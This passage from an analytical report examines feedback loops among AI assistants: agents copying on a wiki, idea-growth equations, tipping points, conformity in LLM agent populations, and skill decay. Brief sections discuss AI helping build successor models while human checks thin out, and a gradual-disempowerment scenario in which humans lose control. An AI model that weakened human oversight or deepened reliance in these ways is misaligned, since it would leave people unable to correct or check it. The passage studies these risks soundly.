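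Even with these doubts, the viral episodes are poor evidence of runaway among agents. If people noticed which posts attracted attention and prompted their agents to write more like them, the feedback loop ran through the people and their audience. Li also found that the content features of an opening post faded quickly as agents replied to one another, halving within 0.72 steps in autonomous threads and 0.58 in human-started ones. At those rates, a first reply retains about 38% and 30% of the original features, respectively, far too little for a topic to sustain itself down a chain of replies.

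### Agents that relied on one another's notes

Agents influenced one another more strongly in a setting where the messages were useful to them. In June 2026, OpenAI agents taking a timed test began leaving notes for one another on a small public wiki, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the edits made under 1,201 usernames.

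New agents could find pages on the wiki through a list of recent edits, and they chose pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of the last 100 edits. Writing on a page moved it back to the top of the list, where the next agent was more likely to choose it. This is positive feedback among agents, observed outside a laboratory. Current visibility mattered much more than past popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of previous writers, a page with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract a new agent as a page with one.

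The feedback loop concentrated agents' attention but did not run away. In the model that best matched the data, 26% of agents' first visits to a page created that page, and the other 74% went to a page that earlier visits had made visible. Each first visit therefore led to 0.74 more on average, so a page attracted about four agents on average (1/(1 − 0.74)), though a few pages attracted more than 40.

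Part of this pattern could be a common shock, since agents with the same task arrived at about the same time and would have wanted the same page anyway. The agents' wording is harder to explain this way. Some called the fourth round of the test "R4" and others "#4", a choice that made no difference to the task. Agents that saw only "#4" on a page wrote "R4" just 5% of the time. The logs don't record what each agent read, but the wording on the page predicted an agent's wording better than the wording in the list of recent edits did.

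Assistants that arrange deliveries or appointments have to use what other assistants tell them, as the wiki agents did, whereas little on Moltbook depended on reading a reply. But the wiki agents were unusual in having no memory. In a human group, somebody usually remembers how things were done before and can object to a new habit. Every agent on the wiki was about an hour old, so the first to write could set a convention for all later agents.

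## Loops with good effects, and what limits them

The OpenAI agents' wiki could become more useful as agents used it, since a note left by one agent might save the next some work. Science has grown similarly for centuries, with each discovery helping people make others. Gabriel and colleagues argue that AI assistants could strengthen loops like these, and that the loops may deserve support if suitably bounded.

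Gabriel and colleagues' main example starts from the worry that economically useful ideas are getting harder to find, which slows growth. Assistants could help researchers find ideas faster, and developers could add those ideas to the training data of later assistants, which would help find still more. Gabriel and colleagues also imagine a similar loop for cooperation, in which assistants gradually accumulate skills that help people work together. They present both loops as possibilities and don't estimate how strong either would be.

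### How ideas lead to more ideas

Economists have a standard equation for the first loop, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In its simplest form it is

dA/dt = δRA^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, dA/dt is the number of new ideas per year, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help on balance, because researchers have more to build on, and negative if they hinder, because the easy discoveries are gone.

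Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δR/A^(1 − φ)

When φ is below 1, the denominator rises with the stock of ideas, so growth slows unless effort rises too. This happens even if φ is 0.5 and every idea makes the next one easier to find, because that benefit grows more slowly than the stock. In the following table, the stock starts at 1, growing at 2% a year, and research effort stays constant.

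| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of ideas after 50 years | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Growth rate after 50 years | 1.3% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock of ideas after 90 years | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Growth rate after 90 years | 1.1% | 2% | 20% |

With φ = 1.5, the stock would become infinite after 100 years, so something the equation leaves out would have to limit its growth before then.

Whether a head start shrinks or grows depends on the same threshold. After 50 years, a 10% lead in the initial stock shrinks to about 7% when φ is 0.5 and grows to about 22% when φ is 1.5.

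With φ = 0.5, research effort has to rise by 1% a year to keep growth at 2% a year. The history of the United States is closer to this case than to those in the other two columns. Output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science*, while the number of researchers has risen enormously.

For growth to accelerate, either φ must rise above 1 or research effort must start to grow with the stock of ideas, A. Assistants might raise φ by finding useful connections between distant fields that no single person has time to read. But the loop that Gabriel and colleagues describe works mainly through effort, since new ideas improve the assistants and better assistants do more research. If effort is proportional to A^s, the equation becomes dA/dt = cA^(φ + s), where c is a constant, and growth accelerates when φ + s is above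 1. With φ = 0.5, this requires each doubling of the stock of ideas to increase research effort by more than 41%.

Effort can also rise without any such loop, if companies buy more computers. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues that AI removes an old limit on effort, because training more scientists means drawing on less able people, whereas anyone with enough chips can run more AI agents. This could speed up science a great deal. But if the money comes from outside the loop, growth lasts only as long as spending keeps rising. A thousand agents running on one model may also have many of the same ideas, and so add less effort than a thousand different researchers would.

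### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research.

Much of the extra work is piling up, though. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent AI users.

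A backlog can stop the loop. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and has the equipment to test ten. An assistant raises the number of hypotheses to 20 a month. The laboratory still tests ten, so after a year 120 are waiting and it may have made no more discoveries than before. The extra hypotheses lead to no extra tests, so the loop gain is zero. The laboratory can still benefit if the assistant helps it choose the ten most promising of the 20, but that improvement is also limited.

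The bottleneck becomes negative feedback when the backlog changes what people do. A scientist who would have to wait a year for a test has less reason to think of another hypothesis, so the number of hypotheses grows more slowly. The laboratory might instead hire technicians or buy a second machine, which shortens the backlog and lets the loop start again.

Even without a queue, a slow step limits how much time can be saved by speeding up the others. If a project takes six months of reading, planning and writing and six months of experiments, an assistant that does the first part ten times as fast shortens the project from 12 months to 6.6. Even an infinitely fast assistant would shorten it only to six months. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing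 accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Faster reading and writing don't relieve a shortage of laboratory time. Yet 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, usually because it would let them finish research tasks faster.

The slow step in research differs between fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to confirm a prediction about what a protein does, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore predicts that AI will accelerate some disciplines more than others, depending on how far they can remove the bottleneck in validation. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu says that computational fields can run the whole loop on a computer, although the cost of large simulations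 and the supply of good data still limit them.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI research is largely computational, and its discoveries improve the tools used to make them, so if the ideas loop is accelerating in any field, it should be accelerating in this one.

In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on its new model, concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives some of the figures behind this conclusion. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but in September staff handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent, up from 7.5% in April, and the other 88% or so still needed human work. An index of the models' abilities, based on 92 tests, rose by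 0.118 points a month after 1 April, up from 0.091 before.

That is an increase of about 30%, but it was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with both no acceleration and a fairly large one. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. These count in the equation as effort from outside the loop.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times at the end of November that advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up model development and improved performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Recursive self-improvement here means AI that helps to develop its successors.

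Things may have changed between the two statements, since Google released several stronger models that autumn. But both could also have been true at once. When φ is below 1, progress slows unless effort keeps rising, so AI could be doing a large and growing share of the work on every new model while the overall pace stays the same. An interview is also weaker evidence than a measured trend, particularly when the speaker runs the company. A clearer test would be whether the index keeps accelerating after adjusting for growth in computing power and staff.

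Whichever account is right, this loop is narrower than the one Gabriel and colleagues describe, because it runs inside one company, mostly through code. The surveys of scientists cover the other half of the broader loop, in which assistants help people find ideas, but they don't measure whether those ideas make later assistants better at research.

### Does agreement lead to more agreement?

The loop for cooperation is easiest to see where people benefit from joining a group that others have already joined. Gabriel and colleagues mention a neighbourhood fireworks show, which residents can watch from the street without paying. If the show costs £1,000, each household pays £20 when 50 share the cost and £10 when 100 do. Every household that joins lowers the price and gives others a reason to join. Getting the first 50 is difficult, since nobody wants to be one of only five. Assistants could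 help by collecting promises to pay that become binding only if enough neighbours make them. This loop also has a natural limit, because it ends once every household has joined.

Assistants might also help people who disagree about what they want. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had small groups in the UK discuss political questions such as immigration and the minimum wage with an AI mediator. Each person wrote an opinion, and the AI drafted statements it predicted the whole group would support. The participants then criticised the leading statement, and the AI revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people chose the AI's statements over those of human mediators 56% of the time. The participants' views also tended to move closer together.

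This shows that mediation has an effect, but not that cooperation feeds itself. Within a discussion, the mediator acts more like negative feedback, because it responds to disagreement with a statement that reduces it. Cooperation would feed itself if agreeing on one question made people more willing to agree on the next, or made more people willing to take part. Researchers could test this by following the same groups through many decisions and removing the mediator from some groups halfway through. If those groups still agreed more easily than groups that had never had a mediator, the earlier agreements would have had a lasting effect of their own.

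Agreement is also not worth having if the group agrees on a mistake. If many groups used the same mediator, the compromises it tends to propose might spread to all of them.

### What makes a loop good

The growth equation includes the number of ideas but not who gains from them. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, conclude that AI increases individual scientists' influence but narrows the range of topics science as a whole studies. A loop could therefore reward everyone who takes part in it while reducing the number of questions being studied.

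Gains can also concentrate. A company with the best assistants may make discoveries first and use the profits to build still better assistants. But Gabriel and colleagues point out that information isn't used up when someone uses it, which makes AI easier to share widely than most earlier technologies. They also cite evidence that lower-skilled workers may gain the most from AI. Whether they do depends on price and access as well as on the technology.

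The bottlenecks that slow the loop could also help people stop it if its effects turn out to be bad. At Google DeepMind, people who correct an agent's code delay the next model, but they can also notice problems with it. As agents complete more changes alone, progress may speed up, and fewer people will be checking the work. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Kavukcuoglu said Google would keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control. That promise will be harder to keep if human checks become the slowest step. A laboratory that automates its experiments faces a similar choice between speed and oversight, though an error in a routine chemistry experiment is usually easier to contain.

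It is harder to find out whether the people affected would endorse a loop's outcome. Their satisfaction while it runs is poor evidence, because people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred flattering replies, which made them less willing to repair their relationships. A loop can also change the standards people judge it by, so it helps to ask them before it starts, and to ask people who aren't taking part.

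Choices that are reasonable individually may add up to an outcome few people want. About half the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also said it had made research in their field more ambitious. A safer project can be a reasonable choice for a scientist who needs results before a grant runs out. The same scientist might object if the whole field stopped taking risks, but would have had no say in that outcome.

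## Tipping points, hysteresis and chaos: why the onset is hard to predict

Many of those scientists might take more risks if enough of their colleagues did so first. Whether the field changes could then depend on a single person. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed why with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person will.

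Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the second person, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else has a threshold low enough to join. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to 1.

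Assistants can have thresholds too. Households might tell their assistants to move their savings once a certain share of a bank's customers have left, with each household choosing its own threshold. An observer who knew the average threshold would still not know whether one departure would empty the bank.

### When a little more variety changes everything

If p is the share of people who have joined so far, and F(p) is the share whose thresholds are p or lower, the share in the next round is

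pₜ₊₁ = F(pₜ)

The slope of F is the loop gain, because it is how many more people join for each extra participant. In the full riot the slope is 1 throughout. Each person brings in exactly one more, so a single gap in the thresholds stops the riot from growing.

Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When their standard deviation is 12, about four people out of 100 end up rioting. At about 12.2, six people riot, and just above 12.2, nearly all 100 do. This is a tipping point, a level at which a small change moves the whole system to a different state.

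The jump can also come long after the change that caused it. If the standard deviation is 12.3 and the crowd is very large, participation takes about 30 rounds to pass 10% and only about six more to reach everyone. For most of that time, an observer would see a small, barely growing disturbance.

In Granovetter's crowd, more varied thresholds make a full cascade possible, whereas in Kohli's simulated market, giving clients different risk settings reduced losses. The difference is probably due to the loop gain, which was very low in Kohli's market. In Granovetter's crowd, each participant can bring in others, and a varied crowd includes the people who link the first few rioters to the rest. Varied settings may therefore be a good safeguard only while the gain is low.

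Chance also affects how many people riot. If each of the 100 thresholds is equally common in a city and crowds of 100 gather at random, a crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody with a threshold of 0, and a 14% chance of containing exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half of crowds therefore end with at most one rioter, although all of them come from the same population.

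In Granovetter's model, people apply their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran simulations in which people sometimes joined too early or too late, and most of the unpredictability disappeared. In the crowd that stalled at one rioter, a person with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of joining in the next round anyway, at the lower of their two main noise settings. On average, about four people will then be rioting, which is enough to get past the gap in thresholds. Noise can also start a cascade in a group where nobody has a threshold of 0.

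An assistant that follows a numerical rule exactly is more like the people in Granovetter's model than those in Macy and Evtushenko's. Handing hesitant human decisions to such assistants might therefore make each decision easier to predict but the group's outcome harder to predict. This is an inference from simulations, and language models asked for a judgement may be as erratic as people.

### Changes that do not reverse

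A simple equation for hysteresis, in which a system stays in its new state even after the conditions that tipped it return to normal, is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Let x measure how much people in a town cooperate, with positive values for a cooperative town and negative values for an uncooperative one, and let r measure how much outside conditions favour cooperation. The term x represents positive feedback, since cooperation encourages more cooperation, and the term −x³ keeps x from growing without limit.

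The town is at rest when r = x³ − x. This curve turns at x = 0.577, where r is −0.385, and at x = −0.577, where r is +0.385. The cooperative state disappears once r falls below −0.385, and the uncooperative state only once r rises above +0.385. Between those values the town can be in either state, depending on its past.

| Outside conditions, r | Cooperation as conditions worsen | Cooperation as conditions improve |
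|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.38 | 1.15 | −0.63 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 |
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

As conditions worsen from 0 to −0.38, cooperation declines by about a third. A further drop of 0.01 destroys it. To get it back, the town must improve conditions past their starting point of 0, to 0.385.

The level of cooperation gives little warning of the fall, but the town recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the tipping point. *Human Values Matter* (2026) looked for this warning sign in simulated communities of language-model agents. If r drops below −0.385 briefly and recovers before x has fallen far, the town returns to its cooperative state.

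### Is cooperation hysteretic?

Gabriel and colleagues cite two works for their suggestion that human cooperation "may well be" hysteretic. One of them, *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (Hintze and Adami, 2012), simulates 1,024 players who meet in groups of five. Each player can pay one unit into a pot, which is multiplied and then shared equally among all five, including those who did not pay. If the multiplier is 3 and everyone pays, each player gets three units back. But only 3/5 of a unit of that comes from the player's own payment, so each does better by not paying. Paying benefits the individual only if the multiplier is above 5.

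Players can also fine those who do not pay, at a small cost to themselves. With the fines in the main simulation, the multiplier at which paying becomes worthwhile is

5 − 4q

where q is the share of players who punish.

Each player acts on fixed probabilities of paying and of punishing, without reasoning. Players who earn more leave more offspring, with occasional mutations. Hintze and Adami slowly raised the multiplier and then lowered it. As it rose, players kept refusing to pay well past 4.15, but as it fell, they kept cooperating until it was back to about 4.15.

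The formula suggests why this hysteresis occurs. While players cooperate, if about a fifth of them punish, paying is worthwhile above a multiplier of 4.2. While they refuse to pay, almost nobody punishes, so the required multiplier is near 5. Being able to punish helped keep the population in whichever state it was already in, and hysteresis was much weaker when players could not punish at all.

The other work is a seminar in which Wolfram Barfuss proposed a research agenda, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022). *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) still lists the conditions that produce hysteresis and abrupt transitions among the open questions. The claim about human cooperation therefore rests mainly on a simulation of evolving players, with no people or AI systems in it, which is hardly enough evidence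 to say "may well" rather than "may".

### Minorities that overturn a convention

Experiments with language-model agents give more direct evidence of tipping. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents, each of which chose a name from a list and succeeded if its choice matched its partner's. After many pairings, the whole population used the same name. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, and looked for the smallest minority that could overturn this convention.

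The researchers counted a convention as overturned when, after the minority arrived, 95% of recent meetings succeeded again. For most of the models, this had to happen within 30 rounds of the population. A smaller minority might have succeeded with more time, so the measured threshold depends partly on how long they waited.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the threshold. They gave a group of 50 copies of a language model a question with two possible answers. They picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the others' answers and asked which side it supported. They repeated this for nine models and 100 questions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs.

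Let m be the margin between the sides, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. For almost every model and question, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the model conforms, and h measures its own leaning towards A.

Take β = 2 and h = 0.1. When the others are evenly divided, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards A and settles there. When nine in ten of the others support B, the same agent chooses A only 6% of the time, and the group stays with B. Both outcomes are stable if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

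√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

This limit is 0.27 when β is 2. The condition held for more than 60% of the questions with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small version of Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never changed their answer. In the example above, their equations imply that 15 stubborn supporters of B would tip a group of 50 from A to B. The group would stay with B after the 15 left, and it would take six stubborn supporters of A to bring it back. This is hysteresis even though no agent remembered earlier turns, because the group's past still affected it through the agents' current answers.

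The experiments broadly matched the equations. On one social question, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the group's opinion. On renewable energy, where the model's own leaning was too strong to allow two stable outcomes, the group returned to its original view after 225 stubborn agents had joined and then left.

The set-up probably exaggerates conformity. The agents had no information except the others' answers, gave no reasons and could not see their own previous answer. An assistant choosing an energy supplier would also have prices and its principal's instructions to consider. But assistants read ratings and popularity rankings, which are also summaries of what others chose, and a small group that posts often can look like a large one.

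Larger groups may be easier to predict. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measured the minority needed to overturn a convention in populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. As the population grew, the outcome depended less on chance, and the required minority approached the size that a simple equation predicted.

### Chaos among agents that learn

A chaotic system never settles, and tiny differences in where it starts eventually produce completely different states. A standard example is the rule

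xₜ₊₁ = 4xₜ(1 − xₜ)

Whether x starts at 0.3000 or 0.3001 makes little difference after five rounds, when the two values are 0.088 and 0.086, but after 12 rounds they are 0.55 and 0.15. Small gaps double each round on average, so measuring the starting value a thousand times as precisely extends a useful forecast by only about ten rounds. Unlike in runaway, x always stays between 0 and 1.

Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer found chaos in a simple model of learning, described in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011). Two players repeatedly choose from a set of actions. The researchers picked the payoffs for every combination of actions at random and then kept them fixed. Each player keeps a score for each action and updates it every round:

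new score = (1 − α) × old score + latest payoff

The latest payoff is what the action would earn on average against the other player's current strategy. A player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × score), where β here measures how strongly the player favours high scores. The parameter α measures forgetting and ranges from 0, where every past round counts equally, to 1, where only the latest round counts.

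The players' strategies may never settle, even though the updates contain no randomness. They cycle under some settings and move chaotically under others. Each player is learning to respond to an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing, partly because of the player's own last adjustment.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla extended the model to larger groups in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016). Hammond and colleagues cite this paper among the evidence that chaos can become the norm as the number of agents increases. This evidence does not establish what share of real interactions would fail to settle, because that share depends on which games are counted, and people rarely face payoffs picked at random.

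Learning agents can also have tipping points. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Leonardos and Piliouras on exploration, which is how often agents try actions that do not currently look best. A small change in the exploration rate can create or destroy states in which the agents would settle, with a potentially unlimited effect on how well they do.

Today's assistants learn very differently from the players in the model, who adjust their strategies after every round of the same game. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed until its developer releases a new version. An assistant can adapt within a conversation or through stored notes, but it does so by interpreting text, which no equation as simple as the one above describes. The learning rule may describe the principals better, since *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* notes that it matches fairly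 well how people learn simple games. Pricing and bidding software that updates constantly is another likely place to find chaos.

Hammond and colleagues' closest example to chaos in advanced AI systems is a 2023 demonstration by Stanislav Fort, who connected a model that describes images to one that draws them, so that each worked from the other's output. Depending on the first input, the loop either remained stable or drifted away from where it began. The drift occurred without any learning.

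### Reliance that raises the cost of going back

Hysteresis can also build up over years of ordinary use. Suppose an accounting firm's staff can prepare a tax return for £40 of their time, and an AI assistant can do it for £30. The firm switches. Two years later the staff are out of practice, and preparing a return themselves would cost £90, including the extra hours and corrected mistakes. The assistant's price now has to rise above £90 before the firm goes back to using its staff, although a price just under £40 was enough to make it switch.

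If most firms do the same, the gap widens. Fewer juniors learn the work, colleges drop the course, and the people who could have taught it retire. A return prepared by hand might then cost £200 at first, because a firm that wanted to go back would also have to pay for the training. The loss of skill caused by relying on assistants gives firms a reason to rely on them even more.

This loop is hard to notice because the assistant does the work, so the finished tax returns still look good even if the staff could no longer prepare them alone. The loss of skill appears only when the assistant is unavailable or makes a mistake that somebody should have caught. A firm could keep its staff in practice by having them do every tenth return by hand, but it would then have higher costs than competitors that didn't.

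To show that skill decay is hysteretic, researchers would have to measure people's unaided work before they adopt an assistant, after they have used it for some time, and again after they have gone back to working alone. A fall between the first two measurements would show only that skills had decayed. If performance recovered within a few weeks of working alone, returning to unaided work would be easy. If the people who knew the work had left the profession, it could be very hard.

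Losing a skill is also not always harmful. If several reliable assistants compete, none can charge £90 for long, and the firm may never need to go back. The danger is greatest when firms depend on one provider, or when people need the skill to judge whether the assistant is right.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They hold that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state until humanity could no longer recover it, which they consider an existential catastrophe. Their scenario does not require a sudden breakthrough or an openly hostile AI system.

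The central claim is that losses of human influence in one area cause losses in the others. For example, a government that gets most of its taxes from wages has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, taxes would come from the companies that own it, and the government would have less reason to do this. People with less political influence would then find it harder to slow further automation. If AI also produced most news and entertainment, it could affect whether people saw any of this as a problem.

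Connecting three loops can make disturbances grow even if they would fade in each loop alone. The three shops each had a gain of 0.40, and links of 0.35 between each pair raised the combined gain to 1.1. With links of 0.25, the combined gain would be 0.9 and every disturbance would fade. The argument therefore shows that a runaway involving the economy, culture and the state is possible, but not how likely it is, which would require estimates of how strongly the three affect one another. Kulveit and colleagues also call for more research and data.

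*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume, openly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. A long pause would give people time to respond. If people's influence is hysteretic, however, a pause could prevent its loss only if it came before the tipping point. A later pause would stop AI from improving but would not restore people's influence over it.

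Societies also contain negative feedback. People who lose work or status can vote, strike, sue or stop buying, and governments have often changed course as a result. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires these responses to weaken before people use them. That could happen, because a strike has little force if employers no longer need the strikers. But people would be able to see the early stages while they still had most of their influence.

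### What tests of single assistants can show

Tipping points are hard to find by testing because they are properties of groups. In Granovetter's crowd, the person whose threshold is 1 is not unusual, and the outcome depends only on whether the crowd contains such a person. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more generally that an AI system can fully meet its specification, including the values written into it, and still do harm when the systems around it adapt. Gabriel and colleagues think it is infeasible to model assistants' effects on society through small controlled experiments alone, and also want continuous monitoring of society.

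De Marzo and colleagues likewise conclude that safety tests on individual agents cannot show with certainty how a group will behave. Their own method suggests the narrower conclusion that most of the danger lies in testing an assistant as if it would always decide alone. The equation for P describes how one agent answers when it sees a list of other agents' answers, and a developer could invent that list. A test of a single assistant can therefore reveal how strongly it conforms, if the test includes some sign of what others are doing.

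Measurements like these can show that a group that takes 15 stubborn agents to tip is safer than one that takes five, but they cannot predict when a group will collapse, because that may depend on when the stubborn agents happen to arrive. Such measurements may work for people too. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments from 2021 in which Andreoni and colleagues used measurable features of the population to predict where a tipping point would be.

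This works less well the closer the group already is to tipping. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, a standard deviation of 12 produces four rioters, and one about 2% higher produces nearly 100. A survey would need about 1,400 people to get its typical error in the standard deviation that low, and even then it could easily put the crowd on the wrong side of the tipping point. A crowd with a standard deviation of 8 would be easy to classify as safe. For groups close to a tipping point, measurement can at least show that they are close.

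The simulations are another source of error. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* warns that language-model agents still behave inconsistently and show biases when they stand in for people. Results from groups that all use one model may also not apply to a mixed population of assistants and humans.

Any such measurement also goes out of date when developers update their models. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models tend to follow the majority more closely. If an update raised β from 1.5 to 2, the limit on h would rise from 0.14 to 0.27. A group of assistants with a leaning of 0.2 would then go from one stable outcome to two, even though each assistant's leaning had not changed.

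## Methods for finding and measuring feedback

Feedback in a real population is harder to measure than one assistant's tendency to conform, because processes without a feedback loop can produce the same data.

Suppose a survey finds that 30% of people whose closest friend uses an AI assistant use one themselves, compared with 23% of people whose friend does not. The friends may have influenced each other, which could be part of a feedback loop. They may have responded to a common shock, such as a free trial at the office where both work. Or people may choose friends who resemble them. If half the population loves gadgets, 40% of gadget lovers and 10% of other people use an assistant, and four in five friendships are between people of the same kind, the survey will find 30% and 23% even if nobody influenced anybody. Knowing which friend started first isn't enough to identify the explanation,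 since gadget lovers probably start sooner. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need either assumptions about how each process works or an experiment that changes one of them.

### Diagrams, stocks and flows

Researchers often begin with a causal-loop diagram, which needs only some knowledge of what affects what. They draw an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it affects, and label the arrow "same" if the two move in the same direction and "opposite" if they don't. A loop is positive feedback if it has an even number of "opposite" arrows, including zero, and negative feedback if it has an odd number.

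In the coffee price war, a lower price at the first shop reduces orders at the second, so the second shop lowers its price. That reduces orders at the first shop, which lowers its price again. Every arrow is "same", so the loop is positive. If the first shop's software also raises the price when stock runs low, the diagram gains a negative loop, in which a lower price brings more orders ("opposite") and more orders raise the price ("same"). The diagram doesn't show which loop is stronger.

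*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) introduces Agentology, a notation for systems that contain AI. Its structure diagrams show who interacts and how. They have separate symbols for deterministic software, probabilistic software and humans, and separate lines for passing on information, communicating, and coordinating through a change in the environment. The last kind of line suits assistants that affect one another only through a price. Agentology's process diagrams show the order of events, with solid arrows from each process to the next and dashed arrows from a later process back to an earlier one to mark positive or negative feedback.

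Two diagrams by Darius and colleagues compare language models retrained on web pages that people have corrected with models retrained on unchecked pages. The notation makes the lack of human correction easy to see, but it doesn't show how strong the effect represented by each arrow is, so a negligible effect looks the same as a dangerous one. Darius and colleagues describe feedback as necessary but not sufficient for a group to behave in ways its members' individual behaviour can't explain.

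A stock-and-flow model adds the quantities. A stock is something that accumulates, such as the reviews on a product page, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or empties. Suppose a product gets 10 new reviews a week in any case, each visible review attracts enough buyers to produce another 0.08 a week, and 10% of reviews drop out of sight each week. The number of visible reviews, R, then changes each week by

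10 + 0.08R − 0.10R

and settles at 10/0.02 = 500, compared with 100 if reviews attracted nobody. If only 7% dropped out of sight each week, R would grow without limit, although the diagram would be the same.

These models produce a path over time that researchers can compare with records. But researchers often have to guess the rates, and if each review produced 0.09 more a week instead of 0.08, R would settle at 1,000. The models also treat everything in a stock as alike, so they could not distinguish Granovetter's two crowds, which differed in one person's threshold.

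### Simulated participants

An agent-based model represents each individual separately. Researchers specify how each agent decides and whom it observes, run the simulation many times and record the range of outcomes. They can also change one condition while holding everything else fixed, as Kohli did with the assistants' risk rules.

Different rules can produce the same outcome. In Thomas Schelling's model from the early 1970s, segregated neighbourhoods emerge from residents' preferences about their neighbours, but discrimination by mortgage lenders could produce the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) therefore describes agent-based models as offering sufficient but not necessary explanations. It also reports that modellers often chose rules because they seemed sensible, that other researchers could almost never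 replicate the results, and that some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs.

To validate a model, researchers check whether it is accurate enough for its purpose. They can vary its assumptions to see whether the result holds, and compare its output with data they did not use to build it. Models of mixed human and AI populations typically assume that the artificial agents are independent, according to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026). This is a poor assumption for assistants that share an underlying model.

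Since 2023 many researchers have used language models instead of written rules to control simulated agents, because a model can read about a situation and respond much as a person might. Researchers disagree about whether these agents can stand in for people. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed the field and found that many studies checked only whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable. They argue that language models may make validation harder, because nobody can fully explain a model's choices and it may be repeating history from its training data. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds that the agents tend towards an "average persona" and vary too little.

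*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) presents a more hopeful view and proposes finding the simplest agent design that reproduces known experiments with people, then using that design to predict what people will do in new situations. Predicting behavior in new situations is the harder test, because a language model's training data may include reports of the known experiments. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still describes the methods for validating such simulations as "nascent".

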